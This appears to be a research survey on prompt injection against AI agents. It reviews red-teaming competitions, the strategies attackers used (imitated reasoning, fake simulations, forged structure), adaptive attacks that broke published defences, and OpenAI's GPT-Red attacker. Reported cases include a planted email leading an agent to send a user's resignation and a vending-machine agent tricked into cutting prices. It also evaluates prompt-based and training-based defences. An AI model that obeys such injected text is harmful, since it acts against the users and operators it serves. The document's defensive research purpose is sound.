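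Two other things could have raised the transfer rates. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Also, the attacks on Opus 4.5 come only from the scenarios it failed, which were probably the easiest to attack, so other models may have been vulnerable in them too.

Korgul and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't specific to this competition. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap, weak model will learn little about a strong one. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score if tested only with attacks on the Qwen model, even though participants had broken a third of its scenarios.

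Some attacks also worked in more than one scenario. The largest group of near-identical attacks, 63 in total, falsely presented the situation as a simulation. With only small changes, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one participant, so a single person's idea can make up a noticeable part of a competition's results.

Newer models did better on the same attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, failed on 16% of the 2,679 attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had adapted those attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so it could fail more often against attacks that were.

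### The 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in the submissions, then grouped similar descriptions by computer and reduced them to 27 strategies. They tagged every attempt with the strategies it seemed to use, about four on average. Most of the 27 belong to four broad types.

| Type | What the tags cover | Success rates of the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source | The model's own reasoning, the system prompt, the user, a person in authority, a tool | 3.4% to 4.3% |
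| Imitating structure | The markers that divide a prompt, the format of a tool call | 3.8% to 4.0% |
| Social pressure | Rewards and threats, urgency, other people's approval, emotional appeals | 1.6% to 4.0% |
| False framing | A simulation, a technical justification, a step the task supposedly needs, a changed meaning for a word | 1.9% to 3.7% |

The remaining tags include plain commands to ignore the rules (3.4%), repetition (3.5%) and encoded or hidden text (3.4%). Imitated reasoning had the highest rate of any tag, at 4.3%.

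The differences are small. Twenty-four of the 27 tags have success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the overall average of 3.2%. Each attempt has about four tags and a success counts towards all of them, so nobody can tell which strategies mattered, if any. An ineffective strategy would still score well if people usually combined it with an effective one.

A strategy's success rate also depends on which models people tried it on. Suppose two strategies work equally well, each succeeding 8% of the time on a weak model and 0.5% of the time on a strong one. If people make 80% of their attempts with the first strategy on the weak model, and 80% of their attempts with the second on the strong one, the overall success rates will be 6.5% and 2.0%. That gap is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest rates among the 27 tags.

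Attackers' skill and habits could also distort the success rates. Experienced attackers may both prefer certain strategies and write better text, and anyone who finds an attack that works will tend to reuse it. The lowest rate, for emotional appeals, comes from about 18 successes in 1,152 attempts, so the habits of a few people could have produced it. The tags therefore can't show which strategies cause success.

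The ranking also varied, with different strategies ranked first for tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents. When the researchers reran the successful attacks, imitated reasoning fell slightly behind three strategies that imitate structure or earlier messages (27% against about 30%).

### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan had held an even larger competition in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They got the agents to break their rules over 62,000 times, and every model eventually did so in every scenario.

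In this competition, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as changing permissions on a system, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. The comparison isn't controlled, because some scenarios allowed only direct attacks and participants chose their own methods. But the gap is consistent with developers having put more effort into resisting hostile users than malicious text in documents.

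These rates aren't comparable with the much lower ones from the later competition. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, which could contain several attempts. This gives an overall rate of 12.7%, whereas dividing the 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts would give about 3.4%. The models were also older than those in the later competition, where attackers usually had to hide what they had done.

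Both competitions found that attacks that work on robust models often work on other models too, and that more capable models are not reliably harder to attack. Zou and colleagues also found that imitating a model's reasoning and imitating a system prompt were among the most common successful strategies.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is tailored to a specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences were of four kinds: extra wording or markers in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filters that look for attacks, and hidden checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Two of the defences, and part of the evaluation, concerned jailbreaks instead of prompt injection.

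The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives results for some of these defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is the standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per case.

| Defence | Kind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
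|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test using only that attack would have made the model look perfectly safe. Training models to resist injection worked no better than the other kinds of defence. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

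The adaptive figures are the share of cases that the search broke at least once, so they aren't comparable with the competition's rates per attempt. Still, the search often needed few queries. In the cases it broke against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that most of the defences are completely broken. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are better, since Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the number of cases broken from about 60 to fewer than 40. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise those numbers too. Even when there was no attack, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

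The same project included a competition with over 500 people, who beat every defence they faced. Its average success rates, again, can be misleading. In one pair of challenges with the same task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% with one. This is probably because different people took part or because participants had learned from the first challenge, not because the filter made the model easier to attack.

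### GPT-Red

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker could test an idea on a simulated copy of the agent and read the copy's full reasoning before settling on an attack. In one case, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

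A stronger successor, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained it by self-play, a method in which opponents improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure. A varied group of defending models earned one for resisting the attack and completing their own tasks, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

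OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, whose scenarios had not been used in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The figure for people is puzzling. Dziemian and colleagues' collection contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so participants must have broken at least 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. OpenAI may have run the model with different settings in its copy of the competition or counted successes differently. The announcement also doesn't include the number of attempts for either side, and people in the original competition had less time with GPT-5.1 because it was added only for the second main round. GPT-Red's lead is large enough that it was probably the better attacker, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

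OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that attacks can transfer from a simulation to a live agent, though an outsider without such a good simulation might not have done as well.

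OpenAI trains its newer models on GPT-Red's attacks but keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* also reports that the company refuses to release it. Keeping it internal is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the 84% figure or using GPT-Red to compare OpenAI's models with others.

OpenAI still uses human and third-party testers. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that the company needs people for attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation and for those that use images.

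### What people and automated attackers each find

Three direct comparisons between people and automated attackers give different answers.

| Comparison | People | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios, all participants together | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, same scenarios, best single participant | 75% | 69% |
| OpenAI, copy of the competition, GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% |

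The first row compares a large group of people with one run of one program. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and there were often hundreds of participants. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the gap almost disappears. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them.

By mid-2026, the best automated attacker had probably overtaken most human testers on tasks of this kind. GPT-Red had far more training than Nasr and colleagues' search, and it could work on every scenario in turn, while people in a competition choose where to spend their time.

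Automated attackers also seem better at long attacks. OpenAI's Atlas attacker steered agents through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas Dziemian and colleagues gave the agent only one turn. Part of this advantage is that a developer can show its attacker the target's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see.

People still supply much of the variety in attacks. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques people used in its public competitions. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a novel class of direct injection, imitated reasoning, with success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1. But in 2025 Zou and colleagues had already reported human attackers using the same broad strategy. GPT-Red may have found a new and stronger form of it, or found it independently.

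Automated attackers can also learn to score well without achieving the goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker got a high score by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand, a job that needs people even when a program finds every attack.

Persistence remains the main advantage of automation. *Beam Model Technical Report*, on the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection (2026), reports that a fixed attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 runs on a set of tests based on AgentDojo. Gray Swan then let Shade make up to 200 attempts at each of 85 other scenarios. Few attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in most of the scenarios.

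Reflection also reports that Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times in 2026 and has opened a three-week contest against complete commercial agents. The earlier competitions tested models in prepared scenarios, so the new contest should better show what attackers can do to real products.

### Do the results match the controlled experiments?

Imitated reasoning has the most consistent support. It did well in Korgul and colleagues' controlled comparison, had the highest rate of the 27 tags and was common among successful attacks in 2025. This matches Ye and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak works much better when it sounds like the model's own reasoning. The agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than the competition's 4.3%, which would mean little alone. However, most of the competition's models weren't writing out any reasoning. OpenAI also reports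 that its version of the attack now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The competition gives less support to the other findings about wording. Telling a model to ignore its instructions was the weakest method in Korgul and colleagues' experiment, but attacks with the closest tag were about average in the competition. Claims that other people had complied or approved were the most persuasive appeal in the experiment, but were also average in the competition. Mixed strategies and different targets could have hidden a real effect, so these results don't refute the experiments. Urgency and repetition were also close to average, which is consistent with the controlled tests that found no benefit from either.

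The competitions provide no further evidence about position or page elements. The organisers fixed where each attack went, so participants couldn't choose a better place. They also made every harmful action resemble the agent's current task, so there were no unrelated actions to compare them with.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Success rates differed by a factor of 17 between the most and least vulnerable models, but by less than a factor of three between the most and least successful strategy tags. The controlled experiments also found large differences between models, but they showed that the application around a model can reverse the ranking. The competition gave every model the same scenarios and removed the developers' filters, so its ranking may not hold for the products people use.

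## Can a better-written prompt protect a model?

A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite the prompt. It can mark the emails as outside text, tell the model how to treat them, or ask the model which instruction it is carrying out. These changes take little effort and don't require access to the model's internals.

### Six changes to the email assistant's prompt

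Suppose the user asks which of today's messages are urgent, and one message contains a planted instruction. The table shows how each defence would change the prompt.

| Defence | Change to the prompt | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | A marker before and after each message, with a rule that the text between them is data | Shows where outside text starts and ends |
| Warning | A sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in messages | Says what to do in a conflict |
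| Repeated request | The user's question again, after the last message | Later text often has more influence |
| Datamarking | A special character in place of every space in the messages | Marks outside text all the way through |
| Encoding | The messages in a code such as Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols | Makes outside text look nothing like the developer's instructions |
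| Referencing | A number on every line, with the user's request as line 1, and a rule that the model must name the line it is answering | Lets software delete answers to any other line |

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses the name spotlighting for delimiters, datamarking and encoding, because all three signal to the model where text came from. Datamarking and encoding also make an email read less like a user's request. That could help if models judge a passage's role partly by its style, as the research on role confusion suggests.

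Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed referencing in *Robustness via Referencing*. They had noticed that models that obeyed an injection sometimes said which instruction they were answering. Their method lets the model answer planted instructions, rather than telling it to ignore them, but has it label each answer with the line number of the instruction. A simple program then removes the answers to planted instructions, so the defence depends on more than the prompt.

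### Do delimiters create a boundary?

In 2023, a training course made with OpenAI recommended delimiters to avoid prompt injection. Willison (2023) showed two ways around them in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*. In the first, the hostile text contained a delimiter. A developer can prevent this by stripping delimiters from outside text or choosing random ones for each request. In the second, the hostile text made the original task look finished without using a delimiter, then set a new task, which the model carried out.

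Willison's explanation is that delimiters are just more tokens in the prompt. They can influence the model's prediction, but they can't stop the text inside them from influencing it too. An attacker can also try an effectively unlimited number of texts.

Hines and colleagues also advise against relying on delimiters, and suggest using random markers for datamarking. If a marker has $k$ characters chosen from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it, which is one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. Random markers are therefore hard to forge, but they don't rule out attacks like Willison's second one, which didn't depend on forgery.

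They argue that spotlighting can help as a signal even though it is not a boundary. They compare it to early telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a conversation could disrupt the call. Engineers stopped this accidental interference by moving the control tones to frequencies outside the range of speech. People could still produce the tones deliberately to make free calls, until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting is like the separate frequencies, and current models have no equivalent of the separate channel.

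This reply accepts Willison's main point, but it also identifies accidental injections as a problem that markers may be good enough to solve. The sender of an email might ask its human reader to delete it after reading, and an assistant might do so. Nobody is adjusting that email to get past the markers, so a defence that usually works is useful.

### Results against fixed attacks

The first tests used only fixed attacks. Hines and colleagues put a simple injection that asked the model to reply with a single keyword into each of 1,000 documents. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than half of the injections succeeded without a defence. Warnings made almost no difference, delimiters halved the success rate, datamarking lowered it to about 3%, and encoding to between 0% and 2%. These results are now out of date, because the models are from 2023 or earlier and the attacks were all variations on one crude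 request.

Chen and colleagues compared more of these defences on somewhat newer models. Each model had to answer 900 questions about short passages, each with an injection promoting a phishing link, an advertisement or propaganda. The success rates below are averages over five types of attack.

| Defence | GPT-4.1, attacks that succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers without an attack |
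|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 78% | 82% |
| Rule against following commands in the passage | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| Warning about malicious users | 18% | 68% | 83% |
| Datamarking | 14% | 62% | 84% |
| Repeated request | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| Referencing | 1% | 0.2% | 88% |

The example prompts in the paper have delimiters around the passage even when there is no other defence. If the tests used the same layout, GPT-4.1 obeyed more than half of the injections when delimiters were the only defence. Datamarking did worst against attacks that made the task look finished, as Willison's did. On Llama, 89% of these attacks succeeded with datamarking and 86% without it.

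Referencing did best by far, but the test suited it because the model only had to produce text, which software can delete afterwards. An agent's tool call takes effect immediately, so the software would have to check the line number before running each call. Referencing also wouldn't catch an injection that changes the answer to the user's own request, such as by adding a false detail to a summary, because the model would give that answer under line 1.

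Prompt defences have helped agents less in some recent tests. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Gemma 4 12B. The attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time without a defence, 34.1% when the request was repeated and 43.9% with spotlighting. On Nemotron-3-Nano, repeating the request nearly halved the rate, from 11.7% to 6.3%, but spotlighting again made little difference.

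*Semantic Overlays* (2026) found that spotlighting improved the separation of instructions from data by about 24 points on a Qwen model and 37 on a Llama model. But in a separate test, no prompt defence brought the success rate of attacks below 84%. A defence can therefore help a model ignore stray questions in a document without protecting it from a deliberate injection.

How well a prompt protects a model also depends on the form of the injection. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compared open commands with camouflaged injections, which present the attacker's preferred conclusion in the professional language of the document. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, markers around the document lowered the success rate of open commands from 39% to 11%, but the rate for camouflaged injections fell only from 21% to 20%. A rule against obeying instructions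 doesn't cover a false claim, and a model that treats the claim as data may still rely on it.

Pai also reports that markers reduced the number of successful camouflaged injections on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 13 to 6 in 90 trials, though this drop could be chance.

### Results against adaptive attacks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the same defences against fixed and adaptive attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In their test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation, and text in the invitation is meant to make the model reveal the user's passport number. Three automated methods each searched for a single text that would work in many conversations. They searched against the model with no defence to produce the fixed attacks, and with the defence in place to produce the adaptive ones. The table gives the lowest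 and highest success rates among the three methods.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of injections, before the invitation | 34% to 68% | 60% to 98% |
| Spotlighting, with markers throughout the text | 13% to 75% | 65% to 82% |
| Paraphrase of the invitation by another model | 18% to 77% | 5% to 95% |
| Warning after the invitation | 0.2% to 6% | 0% to 11% |

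Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Spotlighting looked fairly strong against two of the three fixed attacks, but all three adaptive attacks got past it in most conversations. Paraphrasing was the most consistent defence in Pai's tests, where camouflaged injections succeeded against it 3% to 10% of the time, but it also failed against one adaptive attack, which succeeded 95% of the time on Gemini.

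The warning held up much better, probably partly because of its position. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues added a description of prompt injection to the system instructions, and the success rate of one attack stayed at 98%. Putting the same description after the email lowered the rate to 63%, and a version with one example lowered it to 20%. The effect of position fits the tendency of some models to favour later instructions.

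However, the result is narrow. The attacker wanted the model to reveal private information, and the warning told it not to. The same warning might do nothing against an injection that tells the model to mark a message as read, and it could stop users from sharing their own details when they mean to. The searches for attack text were also imperfect. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so a failed search doesn't prove that no successful text exists.

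*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on more realistic work. It turned three existing tests of agents' abilities into injection tests and gave an automated attacker up to 12 rounds to improve each injection. The task scores come from runs without an attack.

| Measure | No defence | Repeated request | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal apps: attacks that succeeded | 50.0% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
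| Personal apps: task score | 82.5% | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Customer service: attacks that succeeded | 45.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% |
| Customer service: task score | 96.0% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Command line: attacks that succeeded | 44.4% | 22.2% | 37.8% |
| Command line: task score | 82.2% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

Both defences roughly halved the attacker's success, except that spotlighting did little at the command line. This supports Hines and colleagues' view that an imperfect signal can help. But the attacker had only 12 rounds. When Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per case on Gemini 2.5 Pro, their attacks succeeded in at least 95% of cases against either defence. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

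In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested persistence more directly. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Their automated attacker sent ten messages per round to a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot with its safety filters off, trying to extract three secrets from the system prompt. Warnings failed in round 49 and delimiters in round 84. A stated ranking of instructions lasted until round 247, and security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. They seem to have run only one test of each of these defences, so the order could be partly luck.

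In these failures, the attacker got little or nothing for many rounds and then obtained all three secrets in a single reply, so a short test could easily have missed the weakness. Combining all these defences with a filter on incoming messages worked better. In 5,000 attacks, the attacker extracted fragments of the prompt 23 times but none of the secrets. The experiment doesn't show how much of that protection came from the filter.

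For referencing and encoding, the results here come only from attacks that nobody adapted to the defence. Chen and colleagues tested referencing against two automated attacks that use a model's internal calculations, which succeeded 4% to 9% of the time, but those attacks appear to have targeted the model rather than the defence. The researchers considered attacks tailored to the defence impractical because developers rarely publish their prompts. They also accept that an attacker who learned the label for line 1 could make the model put it on the wrong answer, and suggest choosing the labels at random. They tested random labels on the same fixed attacks, which shows that the labels don't break the defence, but not that they stop an attacker who knows about the defence.

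*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) tests a related method against adaptive attacks. The method gets a model to list the instructions it intends to follow and traces where each came from. The paper reports substantial gains on Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. These results make the idea behind referencing more promising, but they don't test Chen and colleagues' version of it.

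### The cost to ordinary work

Tests with a single question can miss the harm a defence does to a model's normal performance. Repeating the request slightly improved Llama's answers in Chen and colleagues' test, but it lowered every task score in the DeepSeek test. Dhouib and colleagues found a larger loss on a test of tool use in longer conversations, where Gemma's score fell from 57 to 33 without any attack. Perhaps the repeated request distracts an agent from what it should do next.

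Other defences have different drawbacks. Datamarking didn't hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on ordinary language tasks, but encoding did, because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. Referencing needs two worked examples in the prompt, because without them some small models used the wrong format, which led the software to delete correct answers. Putting warnings after an email protected Gemini 1.5 Flash better than putting them before it, but it also made summaries of harmless emails worse.

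A defence can also block an attack by making the model fail. With spotlighting, no more than 3% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded, but one attack left 68% of the replies empty, compared with 8% without the defence. A hostile email could then stop the user from getting any list of urgent messages, even though the attack success rate would be low.

A model can also fail less visibly, by leaving something out. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid carrying out an instruction either by treating it as data or by dropping it from the answer. Suppose an assistant is summarising a colleague's email that says "please approve the contract by noon". The assistant shouldn't approve anything, but it should tell the user about the request. A model that has learned from its prompt to ignore instructions in emails might not mention it. *The Hidden Cost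 of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note on the same research, explains that attack success rates and the usual checks of usefulness both miss this loss. A developer can test for it by including harmless requests in the emails and checking that they appear in the summary.

### Why wording can't be a security boundary

Careful prompt wording helps when an attacker gets only one try, or when there is no attacker. It helps much less against someone who can keep trying, because even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of attempts.

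A prompt also can't guarantee protection against untested text, because the warning and the injection are both inputs to the same calculation, and the model's training determines which has more effect. The protection can also change with the model. Shi and colleagues found that results on Gemini 1.5 often didn't hold on Gemini 2.0, so a developer who switches models needs to repeat the tests even if the prompt stays the same.

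A sensible prompt for the email assistant would mark the messages as outside text and put a short reminder after them, provided tests on ordinary inboxes show no serious loss in performance. The developer should still assume that some injections will work. Removing information from the prompt is safer than telling the model to protect it, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

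## Can training teach a model to resist injected instructions?

A company can train a model on thousands of prompts containing planted instructions and reward the answers that don't follow them. Wallace and colleagues introduced this kind of training for the full instruction hierarchy in 2024, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later methods differ mainly in which conflicts between instructions they use and how they score the answers.

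### Training on the hierarchy

A model shouldn't ignore every instruction from a lower-ranked source. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that sells cars, which should speak Spanish if a customer asks but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. They therefore built two kinds of training example.

To teach a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, "The Instruction Hierarchy" split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the prompt. It then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When lower-ranked instructions conflicted with higher-ranked ones, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones.

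To produce the second kind of answer for tasks such as translation, they gave a model a system message telling it not to follow any instructions in the text. They discarded the answers in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest with the warning removed, so that it learned to act as if the warning were there. This made the model much more resistant to injections than stating the hierarchy in the system message did.

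Resistance improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. The researchers still expected powerful attacks to work.

### Preferred and rejected answers

A few months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a simpler scheme with two levels, instructions and data. The application supplies the two separately. Software joins them with reserved separator tokens and removes anything in the data that could imitate a separator. The model trains on ordinary examples mixed with examples whose data contain an extra instruction, which the target answer ignores. This is close to the parameterised prompt that Willison hoped for, but the model still receives a single sequence, so keeping instructions and data apart depends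 on training.

On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to under 2%. Two automated attacks each succeeded 97% of the time without StruQ. It cut that rate to 9% for the one that used a language model to revise its text, but only to 58% for the one guided by the target model's internal calculations.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that StruQ fell short because it showed the model only good answers. Let $x$ be a prompt with an injection, $y_w$ the answer to the real instruction and $y_l$ the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which has no term for $y_l$. A long answer has many equally good wordings, so each one has a tiny probability. Training can make $y_w$ far more likely and still leave most of the probability on other answers, including ones that obey the injection.

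SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function and the data describe a test for prime numbers, followed by an unrelated question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer is the code, and the rejected answer is a reply about dinosaurs. Both answers come from an existing dataset, so a program can build the pairs without human labelling. The training compares the model with a fixed copy from before training. Let $r_w$ be the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the preferred answer has become, and $r_l$ the same for the rejected answer. The training minimises

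$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(r_w - r_l)}\right)$$

When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both zero and the loss is about 0.69. SecAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1. If training makes the rejected answer $e^{50}$ times less likely without changing the probability of the preferred one, $r_l$ is −50, the exponent is −5 and the loss falls to 0.007. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and developers also use it to teach models which answers people like.

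The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack on two models.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign left the quality of ordinary answers unchanged on both models, while StruQ lowered it by about 4.5 points on Llama. The attackers had full access to the trained models, which made the test demanding in one respect. But the test used only 208 prompts, all containing the same injected request to output a particular word, and the models had no tools.

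The follow-up, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), applied an improved version to a 70B Llama model. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the largest loss on the general ability tests was 2.0 points. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later succeeded against a Meta-SecAlign model 96% of the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also reports breaking fine-tuning defences with attacks designed around the model's architecture. The original SecAlign test used attacks optimised against the trained model, so even an adaptive test can be too weak to reveal a vulnerability.

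### Conflicts that a program can grade

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning instead of fixed target answers. The model tries an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They treat the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable answers. The set $A$ starts with every possible answer. Then, for each source in turn from the system down to the tools, let $C$ be the set of answers that satisfy that source, and update $A$ by the rule

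$$A \leftarrow \begin{cases} A \cap C & \text{if } A \cap C \neq \varnothing \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format), the user wants the word "kiwi" included, and a tool result contains an instruction to write plain prose. The first two instructions are compatible, so the model should follow both. A JSON answer can't also be plain prose, so the model should ignore the third.

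Taken literally, this rule is too permissive for an email assistant. An instruction to mark a message as read doesn't contradict a request to list urgent messages, so the rule would let the assistant follow both. The rule needs a condition that outside text can't start new tasks. Wallace and colleagues add this condition by counting unrelated instructions as conflicts.

The grader is a short Python program written for each task. A language model could judge a wider range of answers, but it makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. A program that checks for valid JSON or a leaked PIN applies the same test whatever the attacker writes. To keep that test valid, Guo and colleagues fix the higher-ranked instruction and the program in advance and let the attacker write only the lower-ranked message. They also keep the tasks easy, because otherwise an attacker could win by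 making a task too hard, for example by turning a simple counting task into counting thousands of words.

A second model, without safety training, writes the conflicting messages during training. It tests each message on the current version of the model being trained, gets the grader's result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The conflicts therefore get harder as the model improves. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini this way, with some ordinary tasks mixed in to preserve its other abilities.

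| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Very hard science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
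| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gain in the first row means that the model failed a little over a third as often as before. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks that a program can't grade. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to reveal answers, where it takes judgement to decide whether a hint gives too much away. The score on such tasks rose from 96–97% to 99%, though there was little room to improve. The two injection tests in the table gave different results for how much training helped with tool output.

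Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. These attackers broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52, against 33). The tasks came from IH-Challenge, so the result shows resistance to new attacks on familiar kinds of task. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against a frozen copy of the model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

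Training also made prompt defences less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction made the original GPT-5 mini more resistant to injection but slightly less capable. On the trained model, such additions improved resistance less and reduced ability more, and some made both worse.

### Which conflicts generalise?

The tasks in IH-Challenge mostly involve constraints, such as a required format or a forbidden word. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish constraints from goals. In a request to summarise a paper in exactly three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the number of points is a constraint. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, NVIDIA's training set, so they made 9,544 such conflicts.

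Each example contains two text-processing instructions, each of which can be applied to the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct answer is the user's instruction, word for word, inside the tags. The model has to treat one instruction as data for the other, so it can't succeed by refusing or by leaving the instruction out. A program can compute both the right and the wrong answer, and the researchers used these pairs to train the model with DPO.

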